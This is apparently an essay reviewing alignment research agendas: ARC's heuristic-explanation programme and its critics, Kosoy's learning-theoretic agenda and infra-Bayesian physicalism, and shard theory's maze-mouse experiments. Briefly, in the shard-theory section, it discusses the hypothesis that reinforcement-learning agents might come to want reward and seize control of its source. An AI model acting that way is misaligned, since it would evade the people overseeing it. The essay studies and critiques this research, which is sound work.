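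ARC handled the criticism well. It supported Matolcsi while he wrote, and its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommended the posts to readers. One ARC researcher at first replied that a framework for explaining networks would be valuable even if the larger plan failed, and that empirical regularities could wait. After talking with others, he agreed that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with these regularities, and that ARC should work on both problems in parallel.

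Christiano evidently posted a longer answer under the post in 2026. ARC had previously been willing to accept some facts about a purely computational system without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. It now intends to explain everything in such a system and to accept unexplained facts only about data from outside it. For example, it should be possible to predict, more accurately than by playing out a set of games, how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. If ARC fails at this, according to the reply, it will no longer be able to attribute the failure to an empirical regularity.

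The reply also drops capacity allocation. The explanation now has to cover only the structure that a network acquired in training, and the estimator handles the remaining detail by using more computation. These changes make the plan more ambitious and easier to refute, and the reply presents both as advantages. Matolcsi, the person best placed to judge the new answers, wrote that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with them.

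### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, doubted that heuristic explanations should be central to ARC's plan. Commenting on ARC's 2024 overview, he agreed that studying when parts of a network are independent is useful, but he saw no evidence that a general theory of explanation would come from it. He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who believes that cellular automata, which are simple grid-based programs, underlie all of physics. Such programs can be interesting without supporting a theory of everything.

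Jacob Hilton, who led ARC's research at the time, called Vaintrob's critique the best he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations. He conceded that ARC had concentrated too much on its narrowest version of the idea, and said it had been moving towards less specific ones. He still defended the search for a mathematical notion of explanation, but admitted that his reply did not fully answer Vaintrob's main concern.

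Hilton and Vaintrob also disagreed about how to measure progress. Hilton pointed out that conventional interpretability research had rarely beaten simple baselines at useful tasks. Vaintrob thought this standard too demanding for a young science, because by the same reasoning Darwin would have earned no credit until farmers used his ideas to breed better crops. A year later, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose to judge its own work against a baseline. ARC had already reported a mixed result of this kind in a study of rare outputs from small language models, where a method inspired by heuristic explanations beat plain sampling but lost to a search for inputs that trigger the behaviour.

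In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025), Vaintrob withdrew part of his criticism. He had accused ARC of defending a modest claim about statistics while promising a grand theory that united statistics with logic. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson persuaded him that the no-coincidence principle connects statistics and logic. If a circuit behaves in a way that would be very unlikely for a random circuit, the reason might be a statistical pattern in how someone built it or a theorem, so a complete list of reasons has to include both.

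Vaintrob still doubted the principle's strongest form. A circuit might always output zero because one component tests cases of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, and no case ever fails. Fully explaining the zeros would require knowing whether the hypothesis is true. Kurt Gödel showed that, in any given system of axioms, some true statements of this kind have no proof. Cryptography is a more practical obstacle, because it can hide the reason for a program's behaviour from anyone without a secret key. Vaintrob concluded that any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle is almost certainly false or unprovable, though he thought a restricted version could still guide useful research.

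Winer accepts the point about cryptography. ARC plans to get around it by watching a network throughout training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. Neyman has stated a version of the matching sampling principle for this plan, in which a second program builds the explanation during training and takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If the second program takes about as much time as training itself, a safe AI would cost twice as much to train, which Neyman considers a small price. ARC has not shown that this is possible for any realistic network.

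### Whether failure became easier to detect

| Criterion | What would count as failure | How easily someone could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable properties (2022) | No useful estimator can have them all. | With difficulty, since ARC could respond to an impossibility proof by changing the list. |
| Surprise accounting (2024) | Nothing definite, because the rules for counting bits are incomplete. | Less easily than before. |
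| Iterated expectations (2024) | An estimator predicts its own errors. | Fairly easily for a particular estimator, but a useless one can pass. |
| No-coincidence conjecture (2025) | No efficient checking program exists. | Hardly at all, although the claim is exact. |
| Matching sampling (2025) | An estimator is less accurate than sampling for the same computation. | Easily for a particular estimator and network, but not for the principle as a whole. |

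ARC's criteria did not really become easier to fail until 2025. Surprise accounting was vaguer than the list of properties it supplemented, and the conjecture about circuits was more precise but gave ARC almost no chance of discovering a mistake. The clearest example of the 2025 improvement is the eight-layer result, where anyone can see from ARC's own numbers that the algorithm lost.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) got this clarity partly by starting with an easier problem. It still says it uses the worst-case standard it applied to ELK, but its theorems about random networks hold only on average, so the algorithm could fail on a network that somebody has trained or deliberately designed. Random networks are a reasonable place to start, as long as readers don't mistake success on them for success on the original problem.

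ARC's new criterion is much more open than the one in its ELK contest, where the outcome depended entirely on the judgment of ARC's own staff. ARC has set up a contest with AIcrowd, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, in which entrants try to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. One contestant reports that language models did almost all the work on their entry, including coming up with the ideas.

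Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the second half of 2026. He said his main focus for the next six months would be its research agenda of developing methods to find mechanistic explanations of networks and then use them to detect and correct misalignment. He did not promise a result by the end of that period.

He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. ARC also needs finding the explanation to be not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives that less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass people so broadly that its work becomes obsolete. That is the bottom of the range Matolcsi reported from ARC's staff in 2025. The two estimates may not refer to identical goals, but a year of unusually fast progress does not seem to have raised the odds.

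Christiano also wrote that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because its bet is now specific and falsifiable. He did not say which result would persuade him, but Winer's toy examples are the obvious candidates. By the autumn of 2027, readers should be able to see whether ARC has beaten sampling on even one small trained network.

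## Kosoy's desiderata for the learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy judges progress on her theory of agents by which guarantees she can prove. She has no equivalent of the experiments ARC can now run to check whether its algorithm does worse than sampling. She hopes her theory will eventually let someone prove that a particular AI design is aligned. She calls the project the learning-theoretic agenda because most of its tools come from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a learner can work out from data and how quickly.

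Kosoy set out the agenda in 2018 and reported on it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Both documents consist mostly of desiderata and open problems. She gave no date or probability for solving any of them, so her progress is harder to score than Wentworth's.

### What Kosoy required of a theory

Kosoy started from AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, updates those weights as it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and in 2018 Kosoy listed several further flaws, including that it can make irreversible mistakes and that its hypotheses exclude any world containing another AIXI.

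She did not set out to repair AIXI as an algorithm. She wanted to know which guarantees an intelligent agent can and should satisfy, and treated algorithms mainly as a way to prove that a guarantee is achievable. Her main kind of guarantee is a regret bound. Suppose a world μ runs for T rounds and pays the learner a reward r between 0 and 1 in each. If π is the learner's policy, its regret is

Regret(π, μ) = max over all policies π* of E[r₁ + … + r_T | μ, π*] − E[r₁ + … + r_T | μ, π].

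The first term is what the best policy for μ would earn on average, and the second is what the learner earns. The learner succeeds on a class of hypotheses if, for every world in the class, regret divided by T tends to zero as T grows. Kosoy's own version usually discounts later rewards and lets the discount shrink, which serves much the same purpose as letting T grow.

Suppose one slot machine pays $1 with probability 60% and another with probability 40%, and a player doesn't know which is which. Over 10,000 rounds, she tries each machine 100 times and then stays with the one that paid more. Compared with always playing the better machine, she loses $20 on average by trying the worse one, plus about $4 from the small chance that the trial misleads her. That is about a quarter of a cent per round. Over a million rounds, she can try each machine 1,000 times, and the loss falls to a fiftieth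 of a cent per round. If she alternated between the machines forever, she would lose an average of ten cents per round.

If the reward correctly describes what people want, a regret bound is also to some extent a guarantee of alignment. But nobody knows how to write such a reward, so Kosoy also wanted protocols through which an AI could learn human values, with regret bounds of their own. She hoped to eventually estimate quantities such as the probability that a given AI will be misaligned, though she expected wide margins of error.

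### Traps

A trap is a mistake that the learner cannot undo. In a 2018 discussion of the agenda, Kosoy imagined a panel with two buttons, one leading to heaven and the other to hell. The agent has to press one, and nothing on the panel shows which is which.

Suppose heaven gives a reward of 1 in every round forever and hell gives 0. If the learner presses button A with probability p, its average regret is 1 − p in the world where A leads to heaven, and p in the world where B does. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, however long the game lasts. So no learner can succeed on a class that contains both worlds, and AIXI's class contains both. Traps also make planning harder. Even with only a few simple hypotheses, finding a policy that does nearly as well as possible on average is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast general method and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

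A reader suggested giving up on success in every world and settling for an agent whose initial beliefs suit our world. Evolution could have found such beliefs for humans by trying many. Kosoy replied that an agent with simple initial beliefs can become paranoid. If it thinks raising its left arm may well send it to hell, it will never raise the arm and so never learn otherwise. She wanted a theory that explains why intelligence works in our world, and she thought good average performance across imagined worlds did not explain that.

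In 2018 Kosoy's partial answer to traps was an advisor who already knows which actions are safe and sometimes takes over from the AI. The same reader objected that an advisor who does not understand nuclear reactors cannot judge an AI's plan to build one. Kosoy suggested that the advisor could keep a diary of their reasoning. An AI limited to behaving as the advisor might behave would then have to write explanations too. By 2023 she was also considering other approaches, such as an agent that begins with a few actions it knows to be safe and uses them to discover more.

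### Worlds too complex for the learner

Regret bounds usually assume that the true world is one of the learner's hypotheses. Learning theorists call this assumption realizability, and it fails for any agent that is part of the world it studies. The agent must be able to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent, but the world contains the agent and much else. Two agents that try to model each other run into the same problem. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation finishes.

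A Bayesian learner can go badly wrong in this situation. Suppose the learner is certain that a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 400 flips, the learner has roughly a 65% chance of favouring one of its two false hypotheses by more than 4,000 to 1. More flips do not help, because the learner keeps drifting back and forth between near-certainty in each hypothesis.

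Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this problem, as she explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. This lets a hypothesis describe the parts of the world the agent understands and leave the rest open. For example, the coin learner could hypothesize that heads comes up between 40% and 60% of the time, which is true of the fair coin and of any coin whose bias drifts within those limits.

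Suppose a player has a 40% to 60% chance of winning on slot machine A and a 30% to 90% chance on machine B. The chances may change from round to round within these ranges, and the player doesn't know how. A Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the possibilities within each range. If she uses the midpoints, 50% for A and 60% for B, she plays B. An infra-Bayesian compares the lower limits, 40% and 30%, and plays A.

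Learning becomes possible when the player has more than one such hypothesis. Suppose she thinks B's range might instead be 50% to 70%. The most she can guarantee is 40%, from A, if B's range is wide, or 50%, from B, if it is narrow. Over 10,000 rounds, she can play B and switch to A for good if her wins ever fall 200 short of half the rounds played. With the narrow range, bad luck will almost never make her switch, because 200 wins is at least four standard deviations. With the wide range, she may fall 200 wins behind before switching, but A then gives her at least 40%. Either way, she ends up no more than about 200 wins below the guarantee, or 2% of the rounds. Over a million rounds, a margin of 2,000 wins, or 0.2%, is enough.

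Kosoy had already written down the matching definition of regret in 2018. For a set of worlds Φ it is

Regret(π, Φ) = max over π* of min over μ in Φ of E[total reward | μ, π*] − min over μ in Φ of E[total reward | μ, π].

The player may never find out which range is correct. If B keeps winning 60% of the time, both ranges remain possible, but she is already earning more than either range guarantees.

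Planning for the worst case can make an agent too pessimistic. If the player considers only the wide range and B wins 90% of the time, she will stay with A forever, win at most 60% of the time, and still have zero regret by this definition. An infra-Bayesian guarantee is therefore only as useful as the agent's hypotheses are informative. Kosoy has also not shown that planning for the worst case is the right rule. She conjectures that it follows from a few reasonable axioms, and thinks a proof would resolve much of the doubt about it.

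### The 2023 status report

By 2023 Kosoy had reorganised the agenda around five problems with AIXI, some with several parts. She was "fairly optimistic" that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time. She thought progress had been good for the hours put in and had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole project, though most of the work still lay ahead.

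She updated this assessment in an entry for LessWrong's review of 2023 posts, which ran in the winter of 2024–25. The last column of the table draws on that entry and on newer work.

| What the theory must do | Status Kosoy gave in 2023 | Proved or constructed | Open or conjectured | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefer simple hypotheses, yet learn and plan in realistic computing time | Fast methods exist only for worlds much simpler than ours. She had three candidate languages for describing richer ones. | In one language, planning time grows only polynomially with the length of the description. | Whether any language is rich enough and also fast to learn. Deep learning may already use something like one. | A way to account for running time in a second language, and first results on ambiguous predictions. She called the problem "very much open". |
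| 2a. Cope with traps | Several approaches, no solution | Ordinary regret bounds are impossible, and planning is NP-hard. | Whether agents that learn by running programs can get round this | Several developments on such agents, without an in-depth analysis |
| 2b. Learn simple worlds quickly | The obvious bound is impossible. | A counterexample with a password | A bound that treats unguessable information as chance | None in her review entry |
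| 2c. Learn when no hypothesis is exactly true | Infra-Bayesianism gives one kind of guarantee. | A consistent way to update sets of distributions, and an analysis of simple bandits then awaiting publication | Bounds for agents that have to plan ahead | The bandit results, and a broader framework for robust decisions |
| 2d. Deal with other agents | Straightforward for two players with opposed interests | Such players reach an equilibrium if their hypotheses cover the game. | How agents with different goals learn to cooperate | A theory of haggling, which she called the most promising direction |
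| 3. Value things the agent cannot observe | Definitions, with most questions open | An example showing that three desirable conditions are compatible | Which goals of this kind an agent can learn to pursue | Continuing work by Gergely Szűcs |
| 4. Stop treating the agent's own viewpoint as special | Infra-Bayesian physicalism, with a "bizarre" restriction on values | A rule for deriving which computations a universe runs | Whether the restriction can fit human values | Definitions without the restriction |
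| 5. Recognise agents and infer their goals | A tentative measure of agency | A few basic properties of the measure | Whether behaviour reveals an agent's goals | None in her review entry |

The password counterexample undermines a plausible desideratum, that a world with a short description should be quick to learn. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after typing a password of 20 binary digits. The world is easy to describe and the agent can always start again, but there are about a million possible passwords and it can only try them one by one. Kosoy proposes treating the password as random, so that the agent is not marked down for failing to know something it could not have inferred.

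Her report on the third part of the second problem also partly confirms a guess she made publicly in 2018, that much of decision theory would resolve itself once agents could handle worlds more complex than themselves. One of the puzzles she had in mind is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it foresees a certain choice. Such a predictor is too complex for the agent to simulate. By 2023 Kosoy could represent these situations as infra-Bayesian hypotheses, and she knew of no other approach to unrealizable worlds that could do the same. The confirmation is only partial because her guess also involved value learning and self-modification.

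The fifth problem produced a clear failure. Any behaviour can trivially be explained by some goal. A rock, for example, perfectly meets the goal of lying still. Kosoy's measure therefore scores a system on how well it pursues a goal, minus the complexity of describing that goal and the accompanying beliefs. The rock scores close to zero because a goal tailored to its behaviour is as complicated as the behaviour.

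Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its goals almost uniquely. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked what would happen if someone changed the value of outcomes that the agent never lets happen. Kosoy replied that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated and suggested repairs, and another comment gave a second kind of counterexample. She then added a note beside the conjecture in the report, saying that it was false. Few claims in foundational alignment research are precise enough for a reader to refute in a comment.

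### Papers since 2023

In the 2023 report, Kosoy promised a paper on "imprecise" bandits, slot-machine problems like the one above. The paper became her master's thesis, for which she analysed regret in linear bandits, where the payoffs of many actions depend on the same few unknown quantities. She thought its main value was in expanding the theory of infra-Bayesian regret and strengthening confidence that infra-Bayesianism is viable.

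Kosoy announced two more papers in her review entry, and both have appeared. The first, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, is mainly Appel's work. It attaches a set of probability distributions to each decision, which makes it much more general than the bandit thesis. Kosoy described the results as an infra-Bayesian version of a nearly universal theory of regret for episodic learning, in which the world regularly resets and no mistake is permanent. In 2018 she had called learning without resets or episodes the most relevant kind for studying intelligence. The paper is therefore a substantial advance on the problem of unrealizable worlds, but it makes no progress on traps.

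The other paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning*, belongs to the first problem. It studies learners that can give several answers at once, like a weather forecaster who says "rain or snow". A prediction counts as correct if at least one of the answers is right and none is predictably wrong. Kosoy called these results preliminary. She also mentioned her students' unpublished draft on one of the candidate languages for describing worlds, which she hoped they would finish in 2025.

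Kosoy forecasts papers reliably, at least when she already has the results, but she has made no comparable forecasts about the five problems. Most of the new theorems concern regret in unrealizable worlds, which was already the most developed part of the agenda in 2023. It is natural for mathematics to grow this way, but the number of theorems therefore overstates progress on the list as a whole.

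### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's proposal for an aligned AI is Physicalist Superimitation, which she first called PreDCA. The AI infers its user's goals from the user's behavior and then pursues them much more effectively than the user could.

An AI cannot learn a person's goals through ordinary imitation. In 2018 Kosoy imagined being offered a $100 bet on a chess game against Garry Kasparov, which she would refuse because she would lose. An AI that could beat Kasparov would see only the refusal, and could not tell whether she expected to lose, did not want the money or disliked something about chess. To learn her goals, the AI has to take her limitations into account.

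In the simplest version of the proposal, the AI has a set of hypotheses about the universe and does the following for each one:

1. It finds all the agents in that universe, using the measure of agency.
2. It picks out the user, and discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. It infers the user's goals.

The AI then chooses the policy that best serves the user's goals on average across the remaining hypotheses. To show how the AI could identify the user, Kosoy describes it waking up in a room with one person, who can read everything it writes and whom it can watch through a camera. No other agent interacts with the AI so closely and so early. The AI learns only from the user's life before they met, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

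The proposal depends on infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel's answer to the fourth problem. An agent like AIXI describes the world through its own actions and observations, which can make absurd hypotheses look simple. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of an agent that takes seriously the hypothesis that a constant of physics will double if every pixel in its camera turns the same colour. This hypothesis is short when described in terms of pixels, but it would be enormously long in terms of particles and fields.

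In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel have the agent form hypotheses about physical states and computations. A rule called the bridge transform determines which computations a universe is running. A person's mind counts as a computation, so such an AI can look for people in its model of the universe and care about them whether or not it can see them.

The physics also affects whether the AI and the user agree about the world. Kosoy's criterion for alignment is that the AI should maximise the user's goals as judged by the user's beliefs, updated on whatever else the AI observes. An AI that shared the user's goals but started with very different beliefs could still do something disastrous, for example because it became convinced that it was in a simulation run by someone hostile. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents that start with similar beliefs and see mostly the same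 evidence will reach similar conclusions. She has not stated this conjecture formally.

Kosoy acknowledges other gaps. The proposal is informal, and it specifies what the AI should aim for but gives no algorithm that could run. Inferring the user's goals depends on the measure of agency, whose key conjecture failed. Perfect inference also seems possible only if the user already acts perfectly, in which case the AI could not improve on their actions. Kosoy hopes to solve this by giving the AI more computing power than the user, but has no proof that this would work. She does not know whether the theory should treat humans as physicalist agents. In a footnote, she warns that if another agent were in the room with the user, the AI might serve some mixture of the two.

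### The monotonicity restriction

The gap in the original theory that worried Kosoy most was the monotonicity principle. A physicalist agent could want a computation to run but could not effectively want one not to run.

The restriction follows from planning for the worst case. The original bridge transform always allowed that the universe might be running more computations than the evidence required, even all of them. Suppose an agent wants to prevent a computation that amounts to someone being tortured. Its worst case includes the torture whatever it does, so it has no reason to act.

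About a year after the theory appeared, Kosoy reviewed it for LessWrong. She wrote that she had made little progress on its open problems and that every solution she knew of to the monotonicity problem required accepting something philosophically strange. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she conceded that an AI built on the theory might ignore a user's wish that certain computations never run. She suggested that this might not matter much, since the AI would have no strong incentive to run them itself. But that would not help someone if somebody else was making them suffer.

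By her next review entry, she had sketched a solution, and she now called monotonicity "by far the biggest issue" the framework had faced. Ogren works out the solution in his post. His version of the bridge transform keeps the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the evidence allows, and adds others only where consistency requires them. An agent can now improve its worst case by preventing the torture. He proves that the new transform always yields a valid hypothesis, and that it doesn't change hypotheses that are already about computations.

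This is the best example in the agenda of a researcher naming a serious defect and later reporting a fix. The check was not very independent, because Ogren is married to Kosoy, but anyone who knows the mathematics can verify his proofs. The proofs concern whether the definitions are consistent, and a physicalist agent would still need to learn about its universe in a feasible amount of time. Szűcs, who applied the original theory to quantum mechanics in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, called the framework "still somewhat tentative".

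### Time and staff

Kosoy ended the 2023 report with "See you all in 2028" and a footnote that read "I hope". This is the closest she came to setting a date, and she promised no result by then. Later that year she told Will Petillo that AI capable of threatening humanity was probably still decades away, which is roughly how long her agenda needs. She also argued that if governments delay dangerous AI, researchers should use the extra time to build a theory, so she thinks the work is worth doing even if her timeline is wrong.

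The only practical aim Kosoy set was to recruit researchers. In 2023 she said she had many problems ready for them and planned to spend considerable effort in the coming years on speeding up the work by a significant factor. She has since recorded a series of lectures and taught students on research programmes, two of whom wrote articles on haggling and on running time. But in the review entry she wrote that a shortage of competent researchers was still the bottleneck. Her request in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* for money to hire a third person for her research group raised nothing.

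New researchers also have a lot to learn. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* puts textbooks on functional analysis, category theory and computational complexity before any of her own work. One established researcher, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, praised her insight but reported trouble understanding parts of her view. Matolcsi, who had published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism shortly before the 2023 report, welcomed the report as a summary that had been "sorely missing". He said that until then he had been sending people to another group's work to learn what questions the agenda was meant to answer.

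### How far the theorems are from real systems

These theorems don't show how far Kosoy's theory is from the neural networks behind today's leading AI systems. She told Petillo that she doesn't focus on deep learning because nobody has a good mathematical theory of why it works. One reader who reviewed the 2023 report found the agenda elegant but overrated as a way to reduce extinction risk, compared with plans to automate alignment research. Another thought automation was a reason to value the agenda, because somebody has to decide what the automated researchers should work on, and Kosoy's problems are a good candidate.

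In response to doubts about her theory's relevance, Kosoy says that experiments alone cannot show how an AI will behave once it is far more capable than anything tested. A theory would narrow the question to whether its assumptions hold, much as cryptographers prove a system secure under stated assumptions and then check that nobody is using an easily guessed password. She argues that even without exact calculations, a theory supplies the right concepts, as "heat" and "entropy" do for someone designing an engine. She hopes that other people will eventually explain deep learning and that she can then fit the explanation into her theory.

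When people ask why a particular problem matters, Kosoy gives a more general answer. She argues that an AI lacking some aspect of agency that researchers don't understand is probably too weak to protect people from dangerous AI, while an AI that has it is probably misaligned, because its designers didn't know what they were building. This is a reason to want a complete theory of agents, but it doesn't help researchers judge how complete the current theory is, and it would justify work on any fundamental question about agency equally well.

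Kosoy has, however, described stages that readers could use to judge how far the work has to go. She expects Physicalist Superimitation to pass from an informal model to a toy model, which is rigorous but rests on unrealistic assumptions, and then to a semi-realistic one. The toy model would improve in steps, from needing only to be computable in principle to running in time that grows polynomially with the length of a hypothesis. A semi-realistic model is one that people could conceivably build if all other AI development stopped and they had a century to do it. In 2023 she placed the proposal at the informal stage. Her review entry two winters later listed new results and open problems but did not say whether the proposal had moved to another stage.

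## Shard theory's early claims and its authors' later assessments

Kosoy's theory describes what an ideal agent could guarantee. In early 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope began asking what training actually produces inside a brain or a neural network. Their answer, shard theory, is far less mathematical than Kosoy's work, but within about a year it had led to an experiment on a real network. Turner has since published assessments of the theory, the experiment and his own earlier theorems.

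### The claims of 2022

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of LessWrong posts that began in July, challenged many alignment researchers' assumption that a capable agent trained by reinforcement learning would come to want the reward itself, and might seize control of whatever supplies it. In reinforcement learning, a program gives an agent a numerical reward when it does well and adjusts the agent so that it does well more often.

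Turner answered them in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His argument depends on how the training works. In the simplest version, the program changes the network's internal numbers θ after an action by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the reward, α is a small step size and π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s. Suppose an agent at a fork is equally likely to go left or right, and a single number inside it controls the choice. It goes right and earns a reward of 10. If α is 0.1, the update raises the probability of going right next time from 50% to about 62%. The reward only sets the size of the change. It strengthens whatever computation made the agent turn right, and nothing in the formula requires the agent to know about rewards or want them.

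Turner defined a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over finishing its task when it can't have both. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would qualify if it gave up the pizza to press a button that sends the reward signal directly. He predicted that deep reinforcement learning would not produce agents that mainly value their reward signal.

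Turner and Pope thought that training produces shards, which are learned influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a person whose reward system responds when a friend smiles. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, and over time the person acquires a friendship shard. The claim can be tested in an artificial agent, which should have several goals, each strongest in situations like those where pursuing it earned rewards, and no single goal that it pursues everywhere.

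They also held that human values form through this fairly simple kind of learning, because genes cannot directly specify what a person will care about. If so, AI developers could study people to learn how rewards turn into values. Pope explained this comparison between AI training and learning within a human lifetime in an interview with AXRP (2023). The idea is hard to test because nobody can rerun a childhood with different rewards. Turner has written that the theory predicts people care more about those they can see, because they mostly learned to care about others while in their company. But this tendency was already well known, so it supports the theory only slightly.

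### A mouse trained on cheese

In early 2023 Turner led a team at MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, that looked for shards inside a neural network. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had already trained the network to move a mouse through mazes to find cheese. Its input was a 64 × 64 pixel image of the maze, and it had about 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch. The mouse started at the bottom left. During training the cheese was always within a five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner, and reaching it earned a reward of 10. Training continued until the mouse found the cheese almost every time.

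The team then put the cheese in other places. Sometimes the mouse went to it, and sometimes it ignored the cheese and went towards the top-right corner. Some mazes had a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. In a test set of 2,000 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of those with a decision square. A statistical model fitted on 8,000 other mazes used four distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese, and was correct 83.3% of the time.

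| Distance | Effect on the chance of taking the cheese | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| From the cheese to the top-right square, in a straight line | Farther makes it less likely | −2.786 |
| From the decision square to the cheese, along the path | Farther makes it less likely | −1.084 |
| From the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line | Farther makes it less likely | −0.623 |
| From the decision square to the top-right region, in a straight line | Farther makes it more likely | +1.326 |

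The straight-line distance to the cheese matters most for shard theory, because an agent that only wanted cheese as soon as possible would care how many steps away it was, not how close it looked through a wall. Before the project began, Turner had proposed checking whether visual closeness matters once path length is accounted for, and it did. The two distances are closely related (correlation 0.886), which can make such estimates unreliable, but the team found in a check that the sign of the effect was stable.

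The result rules out a mouse that assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounts both by the number of steps. It does not rule out every explanation based on a single goal, because a more complicated goal could include visual closeness.

### How the team redirected the mouse

The team also changed the mouse's behaviour without retraining the network. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the internal activations without cheese from those with it. The difference, called the "cheese vector", contains 32,768 numbers from a layer about halfway through the network. Subtracting this vector from the layer's activations at every step made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

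Turner's team first guessed that the vector represented a general desire for cheese. Adding it should then have made the mouse seek cheese more, but it had almost no effect. A vector from one maze also usually failed in another. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that subtracting a vector hid the cheese at one place in the image. He predicted that a vector would transfer between mazes with cheese in the same position. It did, and it often transferred even when the positions differed by up to two squares.

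The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly follows the layout of the image. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) identified eleven channels that track the position of the cheese. In one of them, channel 55, the activations are usually around 0.6 where the cheese is and slightly negative elsewhere. When the team changed just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, setting a point in channel 55 to about 5.5, the mouse often went to the matching place in the maze.

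The method worked reliably for targets towards the upper right and less well elsewhere. When the team tried editing all eleven channels in three randomly generated mazes, they could not redirect the mouse at all in one of them. *Paper* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), a summary of the later paper, compared several edits and found that changing all the cheese channels succeeded most often and changing channel 55 alone least often. Its heatmaps show that the mouse is harder to redirect the farther the target is from the route between the starting square and the top-right corner.

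A further test was less convincing. The team replaced the activations in the eleven channels with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should hardly matter when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. The replacement changed the probabilities of the mouse's actions by an average of 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when it was in a different place. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively. Turner wrote that he would have expected stronger results if the team's account were right.

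One reader asked why the team called channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. This is a good objection, because a false sign for free food on the second floor would send hungry people upstairs without changing what they want. Grietzer's finding about the cheese vector also suggests that the edits changed what the mouse saw. The distances in the table are therefore better evidence for shards than the edits are, because they show that the same cheese influences the mouse more in some contexts than in others.

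*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project by another researcher on the same network, found channels near the end of the network that can be read as "go up" or "go right". When the cheese was outside the training region, these channels often pointed to the top right rather than toward the cheese. This result fits both a corner shard outvoting a cheese shard and a single route-finding mechanism failing in unfamiliar mazes.

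### The predictions

Shortly before publishing the first results in March 2023, Turner, who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, invited readers to forecast them. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* lists the questions, and in it Turner committed to sharing the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches. Each member of his team had recorded forecasts during the project, but Turner left the percentages blank for readers to fill in and promised the team's answers in a later retrospective. The percentages below therefore come from readers, not Turner, and at least one reader had already heard something about the results.

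| Question | Readers' probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can editing activations make the mouse reach the cheese at least 90% less often, without much reducing how often it reaches the corner? | 50–70% | Probably. The median probability of turning towards the cheese fell by 96%, which is a slightly different measure. |
| Will the team conclude that the network combines a cheese-seeking policy and a corner-seeking one? | 60–85% | Yes, although the team decided that its goals were richer than these two. |
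| Does the network plan for a single goal? | 0.5–80% | The team concluded that it has several goals that depend on context. |
| Can changing at most 0.01% of activations send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes? | 1–40% | One activation often sufficed, but the March write-up did not count how often. |
| Is the mouse more likely to take cheese that is closer to the decision square in a straight line? | 70% (one reader) | Yes |
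| Is it more likely to take the cheese if the decision square is closer to the top-right region? | 40% (one reader) | No. The estimate had the opposite sign. |

Turner's team had expected "yes" to the last question, because a mouse near the corner is in a situation more like those where it found cheese during training. The team said the result confused it and later concluded that it was probably a statistical artefact. That may be true, but the outcome shows how researchers can keep a theory unchanged after a failed prediction. One commenter had warned about this and suggested that the team also write down what it expected if its assumptions were wrong, so that it couldn't explain away an error and keep the assumptions it liked most.

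The team also had to judge some of its own questions. Two were about what "we will conclude", and one reader wrote "conclude what you want" instead of giving a probability. As in ARC's prize contest, the researchers who judged the result also had the most to gain from it.

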